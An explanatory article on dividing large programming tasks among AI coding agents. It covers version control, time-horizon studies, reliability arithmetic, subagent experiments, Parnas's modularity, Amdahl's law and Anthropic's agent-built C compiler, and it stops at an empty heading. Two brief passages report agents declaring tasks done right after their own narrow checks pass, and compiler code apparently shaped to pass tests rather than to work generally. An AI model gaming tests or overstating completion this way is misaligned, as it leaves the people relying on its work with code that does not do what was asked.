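# Splitting large software tasks into small units for AI agents, and supervising the result

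## What does it mean to split software work into units for AI agents?

Splitting software work into units means dividing a large programming task into pieces that someone can assign, build and check one at a time, then joining the finished pieces into one program. Teams of programmers have worked like this for decades, but the pieces can now go to coding agents, which are AI models that work in a loop of reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. Codex, OpenAI's agent, had almost no users at other organisations in August 2025. By June 2026, around 17% of the active users of ChatGPT and Codex at those organisations used Codex, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

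The person's job also changes. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the write-up of a talk to programmers, Osmani (2026) compares the shift to going from pair programming to managing a team, with less time spent writing code and more spent giving clear instructions and checking whether the result works.

### The vocabulary of shared code

Suppose a small shop has a program that looks up and changes prices in a database. The program's files are in a *repository*, a folder that also stores the history of every change to them. Each entry in that history is a *commit*, a saved set of edits with a short note such as "show prices with tax". Git, the most common version-control tool, keeps the history.

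A *branch* is a line of commits that diverges from the main version, so a programmer can spend a week on a new checkout page without changing the one customers use. A *worktree* is a separate working copy of the repository. Two agents in two worktrees can both edit the file that handles prices without seeing each other's half-finished edits. This separation covers only the repository's files. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which two subagents (agents started by another agent) each deleted and rebuilt the same temporary folder for their own test data.

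To *merge* is to combine separately made changes into one version. If the changes touch different lines, Git combines them automatically. If one branch sets the tax rate to 20% and another sets it to 21%, Git stops and someone has to choose. Programmers call this a *textual conflict*. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge that displays the changed lines so colleagues can comment on them before anyone accepts it.

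An *interface* consists of the functions, data formats and rules through which one part of a program uses another. The shop's checkout might call a price function to get the price of tea as a whole number of pence. If someone changes that function to return pounds, the checkout still runs but charges a hundredth of the price. A *test suite* is a set of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a test might set the price of tea to 100, look it up, and check that the result is 100. Many tests run one part alone, while integration tests run several parts together.

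### What an agent does in a session, and how far it gets

A session begins with a written request. The model replies with an action, such as a command to open a file. The software around the model carries out the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model uses to pick its next action. An agent asked for a function that updates many prices at once would typically search the repository for "price", read the results, write the function, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes how this can continue for minutes or hours without a person.

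The conversation with an agent has a maximum length, called the context window, and every file and error message uses up some of it. Osmani warns that an agent loses important details as the conversation grows, and that in a large codebase it may miss constraints outside its current view.

An agent in a new session also depends on what people have written down, because it lacks a long-time programmer's memory of, for example, why the tax calculation code looks so odd. Many teams therefore keep a file of standing instructions in the repository. Osmani cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich in which developer-written files improved agents' success by about 4%, while model-written files lowered it by about 3% and raised costs by more than 20%. These effects are small, and a page of general advice evidently doesn't replace a good description of the task.

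An agent also relies on the checks it can run, and it fixes the problems that failing tests reveal. If no test covers refunds, it can break refunds and still finish with every test passing. It can write more tests itself, but Osmani notes that these may be technically valid and still miss the cases that matter.

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can finish is the time horizon, defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6,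 with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

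OpenAI's figures on its own researchers are closer to daily work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents finish less often without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. Estimated success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a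 model to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same data that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. At 80% reliability, Naam's extrapolation from METR-style scores gives a task length of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes for its own work. The two estimates are compatible, since an agent may well finish a day-long task and then fail at a half-hour one. For someone whose program needs ten units that all work, that failure matters more than the longest task the agent has completed.

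METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Most large software projects contain both kinds of work.

### From specification to review

Say the shop wants its price pages to load faster, and wants staff to be able to upload a whole price list at once. Somebody first has to specify the work, which means writing down what the finished program must do. An agent can draft the text and point out gaps, but only the shop's people can decide whether an upload should overwrite a discount. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* also leave the rules that must hold across the whole program to the person. One such rule here would be that a price page always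 shows the current price.

The next step is to divide the task into units and note which units need the results of others. For example, one unit could be keeping recently used prices in memory, and another could be the upload. A lead agent, which divides a task and gives the units to other agents, can propose the division. UT Austin still makes the person responsible for the division, and for setting limits in advance on how many agents run and how much they may spend.

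A script or a lead agent can assign a unit, which means giving an agent its part of the specification and a place to work, usually a worktree. For risky units, Osmani recommends a written plan that the lead accepts or rejects before any code exists. In one demonstration, the lead rejected a plan that omitted a necessary database change. The agent then does almost all of the building. In UT Austin's scheme, it must stay within its unit's files and report any conflict with other work instead of quietly taking on more.

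Tests run after each attempt while the agent is still building, and the team can set up its tools so that no agent can mark a unit as done until the tests pass. This checking doesn't need a person, but a person still needs to help decide what the tests cover, because an agent that has misread the specification will tend to write tests that repeat the mistake.

A script can also merge the finished branches. After every batch it should rerun the tests on the combined program, and UT Austin treats that run as the authoritative one. Someone still has to review the pull request and decide whether to accept it. Agents can do a first reading, and Osmani suggests one reviewing agent for every three or four that build. But the person answers for how the combined program behaves, and human attention runs out long before agent capacity does, which is why Osmani calls verification the new bottleneck.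 People also step in before review. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### Three arrangements of the work

People speak of splitting work for agents when they mean quite different things.

One agent can do the units in sequence, so that each unit starts from code that contains the earlier ones. Osmani describes a popular version, the Ralph Loop, in which the agent takes the next task from a list, makes the change, runs the tests, commits if they pass, and starts again with an empty conversation. The next round gets the context it needs from the commit history, the task list and a progress log.

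Several agents can work in parallel under one plan. In Osmani's small example, a program for storing bookmarks, one subagent builds the storage while another writes the rules for valid input. A third connects the program to the web after receiving written reports from both. No lead agent is needed to schedule the work, as long as all the agents work from one list. UT Austin describes a much larger project at Anthropic, where sixteen agents with no lead spent two weeks and just under $20,000 on a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler came to about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository, and had to try again if its claim conflicted with another's.

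Several people can also each have an agent work on the same code, perhaps with no common plan. Each agent starts from the main version as it stood when the agent began, and the changes are first brought together as pull requests. One person who opens several sessions without thinking about how the tasks overlap is in much the same position. OpenAI reports that its researchers often run sessions concurrently.

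Whether agents work in sequence or in parallel can matter a great deal when their tasks conflict. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes a set of hard cases it classes as contradictory. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a single hand-off from one agent to the next succeeded in 60% of these cases. The best parallel set-up succeeded in 28%, even with a model reconciling the changes afterwards. When tasks are independent, working in parallel saves time and does no harm.

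### The central difficulty

The shop's two units come from an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026). One agent speeds up the price pages with a cache, which keeps a copy in memory of each price the program has looked up. The agent also changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, working from the old code, writes the upload, which puts new prices directly into the database. Each change works when tested alone. They touch different lines, so Git merges them without a conflict.

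Then a customer looks up the price of tea, which is 100, and the program keeps a copy. Staff upload a list that cuts the price to 80, but the next customer still sees 100.

Each agent completed its own unit correctly. The rule that every price change must clear the stored copy did not exist when work on the upload began, and neither unit included the specification's broader rule that a page always shows the current price. Programmers call this a semantic conflict. Putting the two changes in separate files would not have prevented it. According to UT Austin's slides, agents that share a rule that is still changing depend on each other's work even when they edit different files. An agent that wrote the upload after the cache was in place could have cleared the stored copies. Rerunning both units' tests on the merged program might not reveal the conflict unless one test looks up a price, uploads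 a new list and looks up the same price again, and someone has to know about both units to think of that test.

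## Why split the work when one agent can run for hours?

Splitting the work caused the shop's stale price, and one agent that runs for hours would have had time for both units. So a split needs a benefit that justifies the risk. It could let someone check each piece before the next one depends on it, let every agent start with an empty conversation, lead to more modular code, or save time.

### The arithmetic of twenty units

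Suppose a program has 20 units and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.95. If nobody checks the work and errors are independent, all 20 are right with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

If a check after each unit catches 80% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, the agent can redo the units that fail. On average, 100 attempts produce 95 right units and five wrong ones, one of which passes the check. An accepted unit is therefore right with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 0.99, and all 20 are right with probability 0.81. Apart from the checks, this adds very little work, since the agent redoes fewer than one unit on average across all 20.

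Checking only at the end works less well. Say the team applies the same 80% check to the finished program, and the agent starts over whenever the program fails. An accepted program is right with probability 0.74, and getting one takes about two complete builds. An agent would normally repair the program instead of starting over, so the real gap is narrower. But a fault found right after unit 3 still takes less work to fix than one found after unit 20.

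These figures leave out the interfaces. In the shop, the program was wrong even though both units were right. Suppose each interface has a 2% chance of a fault that no check on a single unit can catch. If each unit uses only the one before it, there are 19 interfaces, and the probability that the whole program works drops from 0.81 to 0.55. If every unit uses every other, there are 190 interfaces, and the probability is under 0.02. Better units would hardly help then, because even with 20 perfect units it would be only about 0.02. Tests of the combined program would help much more. If they caught 80% of the interface faults and someone redid those interfaces, the probability would rise to about 0.37.

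All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is often wrong in software. Agents that run on the same model and read the same specification can misread it in the same way. If errors always occurred together, all 20 units would be right with probability 0.95 even without checks. But a checking agent may share the misreading, and then it will catch far fewer than 80% of the errors.

A second attempt isn't independent of the first either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian of cases where METR ran an agent several times on the same task. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of those cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. So a unit that has failed once is more likely than the others to fail on its next attempt. For the interfaces, dependence might make the estimate of 0.02 too pessimistic, because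 many of the 190 pairs may go through one shared data format, and a single fix would then repair them all.

### Does cutting help without checks?

The increase from 0.36 to 0.81 came from the check, and splitting the task only provided places to put one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model in which this is exactly true.

Ord, like METR, measures a task by how long it takes a human, and assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time. The agent then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of 13.5 hours gets a one-hour unit right 95% of the time and a 20-hour program right 36% of the time. Splitting the program doesn't change its chance of success, because the pieces must all succeed and their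 lengths still add up to 20 hours. In Ord's example, one 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks.

The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. It implies that the task length an agent manages 80% of the time is about a third of the length it manages half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

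In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had convinced Ord that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The new formula for the probability of success is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant when k = 1 and falls when k is below 1. For AI agents, k was about 0.6.

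If this describes what happens inside a task, splitting without checks makes success much less likely, because every piece restarts in the risky early phase. One agent gets the 20-hour program right 36% of the time. If the program is split into one-hour pieces and k = 0.6, each piece succeeds 84% of the time, but all 20 succeed only 3% of the time.

Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show that the failure rate falls during a task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and averaging over a mix of them makes the failure rate appear to fall, even if it is constant or rising within every task. Using repeated runs of the same task, which are more informative, Zhao found signs of a rising rate for five frontier models in the older of two METR data releases. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. If the rate does rise, say with k = 1.5, the same program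 split into 20 pieces would succeed 80% of the time without any checks.

So the formula can make unchecked splitting look very bad or very good, depending on a number nobody has established. Zhao's result depends on assumptions the data can't test, and it may only mean that human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Settling the question would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

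### A million steps without an error

Splitting can go very far when the work is checked. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will on average make its first mistake after about 100 moves.

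Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to a single wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting selects a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle is solved correctly more than 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of solving it would be practically zero.

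Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, so the system also threw away answers that were badly formatted or very long. Such answers were often a sign that the model had kept repeating the same reasoning. The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and made no errors, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The pieces had to be tiny because the system counted answers as votes for the same thing only if they were identical. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, about 37% of its 100-move answers are entirely right, but only about 4 in 100,000 of its 1,000-move answers are. The number of answers needed to get enough matches therefore grows exponentially with the length of a piece.

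Ordinary software lacks most of what made this work. The next call needs only the position of the disks, whereas an agent adding the shop's upload needs to know about the cache. Each move had one right answer, but two correct versions of an upload function could differ on every line, so voting between them requires some way to tell whether they do the same thing, which again requires tests. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they say the experiment is about carrying out a plan rather than finding one. The errors were also nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times.

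### One agent against a team

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested splitting on whole programs, using 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, ten chosen at random from each level of difficulty. In NL2Repo, an agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy, called the *reference program*, that the agent can run but not look inside. The new code has to behave in the same way as the reference program. The score is the share of *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees, that the finished work passes.

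One Codex agent either worked alone or received an extra sentence that allowed it to delegate independent parts to subagents, up to 20 at once. The agent decided how to divide the work. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours, whichever came first. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and repeated the ProgramBench runs with its two successors.

| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents | Minutes alone | Minutes with subagents |
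|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 | 27 | 19 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 | 39 | 40 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 | 18 | 24 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 | 61 | 52 |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect how much text the models processed. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest gain, but more than half of it comes from a single task on which the lone agent did very badly. The median gain with that model was 1.5 points.

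These differences are small relative to the noise in the measurements. Each set-up had only one to three runs per task, and two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the gain from subagents changed sign when the researchers repeated the comparison. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the average gain is −3.3 to +8.4 points. The best evidence for a real gain is that it appeared in all three model generations.

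Even this gain disappears at equal cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, after spending $3, a lone agent has a program that passes 68% of the tests, while a team has nothing that runs. The lone agent stays ahead until each has spent about $23. Teams with cheaper subagents still cost more than the lone agent and finished about 2 points below it on both benchmarks.

Whether a team saves time depends on how separable the parts are. NL2Repo's tests check each module by itself, so modules that subagents write in parallel earn points early. After five minutes, the teams had scored 47% and the lone agents 17%. ProgramBench's tests run the complete program, so none can pass until a file connects the modules. The lead agents wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the lone agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's teams had no early advantage.

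Lyu and colleagues ran a smaller test of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with one run per task. Subagents added 4.7 points on ProgramBench at 3.1 times the cost, and added nothing on NL2Repo. In six further pairs of runs on two hard tasks, a single agent given four hours scored about as well on average as a team given two hours. The time saved may be worth paying for if someone has a deadline.

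### More checking on hard tasks

The ProgramBench gains were larger on hard tasks, so the researchers looked closely at sixteen of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a lone agent averaged 56.4% on these tasks, and subagents added 8.8 points. Subagents added 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and only 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, where a lone agent already scored 73.5%.

The gain from using subagents has declined unevenly as models have improved, so better models may not make subagents unnecessary. Over three model generations, gains of 15 to 30 points on four of the tasks shrank to between 2 and 4. On a fifth, a network library called quinn, an 18-point gain became a 28-point loss because one subagent's module made every client call wait 30 seconds. Yet on the ten hard tasks from the random sample, which include quinn, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points.

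The gains were big with GPT-5.6 Sol because the lone agent stopped too early. The researchers read 17 of its runs by hand, and in every one it stopped right after one of its own checks passed. While rebuilding a database tool called skeema, it never tested its program against a database it could reach. With a typing-practice tool, it mixed normal output and error messages together when comparing its version with the original, so it missed that its version sent errors to the wrong place.

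On the four tasks with the biggest gains, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead agent wrote all the final code. Its subagents tried out the reference program and reported what it did, so the team mainly split up the checking.

A lone agent can also do such checks if told to. Lyu and colleagues added a sentence telling it to try every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing code, record the exact results, and check each of them before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this gained 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents gained 8.8 points and cost 275% more. On atlas, a database schema tool, the lone agent's score rose from 47% to 75%, close to the team's 77%. Most of the improvement again comes from a few tasks, and the median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 with subagents.

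The sentence did little for the newer models. Scores rose 0.8 points with GPT-6 Sol and fell 1.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for more than an hour before stopping. The sentence also requires a reference program. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, the researchers instead told the lone agent to check every example in the specification. Its scores fell on all four, while using subagents raised scores on three.

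Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, also found that exploring the reference program was the best use of extra agents. They built their own team software and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In one version, the lead agent delegated only planning, which here meant trying out the reference program before anyone wrote code. That team scored as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. A cheap model was good enough for planning, but when it wrote the code, the team scored lower than a lone agent. On a smaller benchmark that supplies the file layout, extra agents helped most with writing the code.

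Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues saw them on hard ones. Samway and colleagues ran their models at medium reasoning effort, and their lone agent made only about 20 tool calls per task. It may have missed points on easy tasks that a more thorough agent would have picked up, which could explain the difference, but neither group tested this. Samway's teams also cost three to seven times as much as a lone agent and usually took longer. Samway and colleagues didn't give the lone agent an equal budget, so their results can't show that a team is the better way to spend the money.

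### Fresh sessions

Agents can stop too early, but they can also keep working without making progress. On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues made agents continue each time they stopped, for up to 20 hours. After 8 to 12 hours, when the single agent's score was rising only slowly, the researchers started two sessions from its code. One kept the old conversation, and the other cleared it every three hours, leaving the agent with only its code and notes.

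The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two model generations. The early lead was usually about half a point, and the final scores were close in five of the six comparisons.

The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol's work on delta, a program that displays the differences between files. The notes in the old conversation listed one open item, the colouring of code in different programming languages. In the next hour, the agent spent 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program on that item and passed no more tests. The item accounted for only one of the 173 hidden tests still failing. In two fresh sessions, the agent reread the manual and tried many different features. Within an hour, it passed 19 more tests in one session and 48 more in the other.

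After $153 of total spending on delta, the two series of fresh sessions had reached 92% and 89%, while the agent with the old conversation had reached 83%. A team that built the program from scratch reached 90% for the same money. The lower score of the agent with the old conversation looks a bit like Zhao's rising failure rate, at least on delta, but the remedy doesn't require a team. When the researchers gave the same stalled code to a new team, the code improved sooner than it did with fresh single sessions, but no further at equal cost.

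### Modular code, and what breaks it

With the older GPT-5.6 Sol, fresh sessions didn't close the gap between the lone agent and the team on delta. The team reached 84% for $260, and the lone agent reached 75%. The lone agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team split its code into 22 files with simpler functions. Smaller modules may make a long project easier to keep improving. The original program is also modular.

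But the evidence for this is thin. Lyu and colleagues chose the three tasks instead of drawing them at random, and the team ended clearly ahead only on delta. On lightningcss, a tool that compresses style sheets, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone also kept everything in one file, yet it ended about level with the team. A lone agent can also write modular code. GPT-6.1 Sol working alone spread its code over a median of 21 files in these long runs. But asking for modules isn't enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol got the team's instructions on delta without any subagents, it made up at most a quarter of the team's lead.

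Modules also don't protect a program from *coupling*, the degree to which a change in one part requires changes in another or breaks it. In the long runs, most of the damage that the researchers could trace occurred when an agent edited code that every input passes through, usually to add an error check, and the new check rejected valid inputs that other features needed. This pattern accounted for 15 of the 22 traceable breaks in team runs and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs.

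Lone agents make this mistake too, but it did more damage in the teams. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the teams permanently lost about 14 passing tests per hour, compared with 1.4 for the lone agents. Most of the teams' coupling breaks didn't involve a subagent's code. In 14 of the 15, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none of those tests used an input that the new check rejected.

The worst case was solar, a compiler for the blockchain language Solidity. The lead agent added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, so it missed the fault. The team finished at 46% and the lone agent at 66%. Two repeats that lost fewer tests still ended below the lone agent, so the faulty check explains only part of the difference. New sessions that took over the broken code wrote their own multi-line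 test programs, found the fault within 4 to 38 minutes, and fixed it.

As an extra case, the researchers tested lua, an interpreter for a small programming language, once with a team for two hours and once with a lone agent for four. The team's lead wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The libraries passed a few tests that the lone agent's program failed, but the team scored 90% overall, against the lone agent's 95%, because nobody on the team wrote some of the necessary code.

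Of the 76 tests that only the lone agent's program passed, 69 need the core's call stack, its record of which functions are currently running. Two of the libraries need to access that record, one to inspect a running program and the other to pause and resume functions. The lead agent hadn't made the record available to them, and no subagent had the job of doing so.

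## Which tasks divide cleanly?

A task divides cleanly when almost none of its units depend on something that no subagent was assigned to provide. Two of Lua's nine libraries had such a dependency, because they needed a record inside the core that was not part of any subagent's job.

Suppose the shop wants to export its price list in five file formats, and each exporter calls one function that returns all the prices. Five agents can write the exporters without knowing about each other, as long as nobody changes that function while they work. It also helps that there is only one interface.

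The exporters only read prices, so they share little *state*, meaning data or resources that more than one unit can change. The upload changes prices and the cache keeps copies of them, so those two units interfere even though neither calls the other. Agents can also share state outside the program, such as a test database or a disk.

Each exporter also has its own test. If the spreadsheet comes out wrong, one test fails and one agent has to investigate. On ProgramBench, where the tests run the complete program, a failure could come from any unit.

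Finally, no open decision should hold up every unit. If the shop hasn't settled whether exported prices include tax, all five agents must wait or guess. Someone can often fix this by making the decision before the agents start.

### Parnas's indexing program

The same program can divide well or badly depending on where someone cuts it. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed this with a program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. "Price of tea" also appears as "of tea price" and "tea price of", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

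Parnas first divided the program by the order of processing, as most programmers would. One module reads the lines and stores them in memory, the next makes a table of the shifted versions, a third sorts the table, and a fourth prints it. A fifth runs the others in turn. Each module works directly on the tables that earlier ones left in memory, so they all depend on details such as how four characters are packed into each memory cell.

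In the second division, a line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules can access it only through functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. Another module offers similar functions for the shifted lines. Other modules call these functions the same way whether the shifted lines are stored or computed on request.

The two divisions differ in how many modules must change when a design decision changes. If the text no longer fits in memory, or the packing of characters proves wasteful, every module in the first division has to change, but only line storage has to change in the second. The first division's printing module also requires a finished list, so sorting entries as they are needed instead of all at once would mean changing that module as well as the sorting module. In the second division, only the sorting module would change.

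Parnas concluded that dividing a program by starting from the order of processing is "almost always incorrect". He said designers should instead list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the rest, which he called *information hiding*. Both ways of dividing the work might even produce the same running program, but they differ in what each programmer has to know while writing it.

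This affects how soon the teams can start working separately. In the first division, they must design the shared tables together. In the second, they mainly have to agree on function names, inputs and outputs, which takes much less time.

Parnas also recommended putting a data structure and all the code that reads or changes it in one module. Under that rule, the shop's upload would have called the existing update function instead of writing to the database itself. The other agent changed that function to clear the stored copies, so the merged program would have shown the right price.

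Parnas argues mostly from this one small program, and he called his claim that the second division is easier to understand a subjective judgement. Information hiding also protects only against changes that someone foresaw. Parnas even found a mistake in the second division. The module for shifted lines had to supply them in a particular order that no other module needed, and this requirement ruled out some simpler designs.

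### Amdahl's law

Even a well-divided task has parts that can't run side by side. Amdahl's law, a 1960s formula for computers with several processors, gives the effect on speed. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n agents, the whole task goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If seven hours of a ten-hour task can run in parallel, ten agents can finish that part in 42 minutes, but the rest still takes three hours. The whole task takes 3.7 hours, a speedup of 2.7. A hundred agents would need 3.07 hours, and no number of agents gives a speedup of more than about 3.3.

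The three hours that can't be split among agents often include the time a person spends specifying and reviewing the work. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) was at first sceptical of parallel agents because a programmer who can barely review one agent's output gains little from a second. Willison later came to favour them, but could still review and merge only one significant change at a time. If a better specification and an easier review halved the three hours, ten agents would finish the task in 2.2 hours, while even a thousand agents would need just over three hours without that reduction.

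In the NL2Repo runs, teams with up to 20 subagents finished about 1.4 times as fast as lone agents. By Amdahl's law, that would mean only about 30% of the work ran in parallel. The true share may be higher, since the teams also did more work in total.

The law is too optimistic because it ignores the extra work that dividing a task creates. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing applications each used the fewest tokens (pieces of text read or written) in teams of about eight. In larger teams each agent used more, so the total rose faster than the number of agents.

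### The C compiler

Some of the work on Anthropic's sixteen-agent compiler, from February 2026, divided with almost no effort, and some didn't divide at all. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the goal as a C compiler, written from scratch in Rust, that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000.

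Each agent had its own copy of the repository in an isolated environment. It worked in a version of the Ralph Loop and usually took on whatever problem seemed most obvious. Textual conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them without help.

At first, each unit was one failing test. Compiler test suites contain many small C programs, and two of them often fail for unrelated reasons, so one agent could work on reading "if" statements while another worked on generating code for functions. An agent could check its fix by rerunning the test, without waiting for anyone. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

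This progress stopped when the agents reached the kernel, because compiling it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. C compilers translate each source file separately, and another program joins the results, so two compilers can each translate part of the same kernel. Carlini's test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had translated. If it failed, the script could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. If one file out of 1,000 were at fault, halving the remaining candidates each time would find it in about ten builds.

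GCC supplied a separate check for each group of files, so each agent could now fix a different bug in a different file. Using GCC hadn't changed the new compiler's design or any of its interfaces, so separate checks were evidently what the task had lacked. They missed some pairs of files that worked individually but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini still did a lot of work, mostly on the tests and the environment around the agents. Tests had to print only a few lines, because long output filled up the agents' conversations. A fast mode ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents. One commenter in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that an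 engineer still had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way out when all sixteen agents got stuck.

The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but Carlini also lists its limitations. On ordinary PC processors, the kernel needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for it, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. The compiler's own tools for the final steps of compilation were still buggy, and it can't build some projects. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none.

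Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. By then, the remaining problems were no longer independent.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is a review of the code by the founder of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Lattner found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which follows designs that universities teach. So the biggest decision, which could have held up all sixteen agents, was settled from the start. A team writing a program with no textbook design wouldn't have that advantage.

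Lattner compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and found nothing new in it. Several design choices seemed intended to pass tests rather than handle C in general, and Lattner expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite. The way the work was divided may have contributed to this, because an agent assigned a failing test finishes when the test passes, whether or not the fix is general. Carlini did assign one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design, but these jobs were added to hundreds of narrow ones.

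### Migrations

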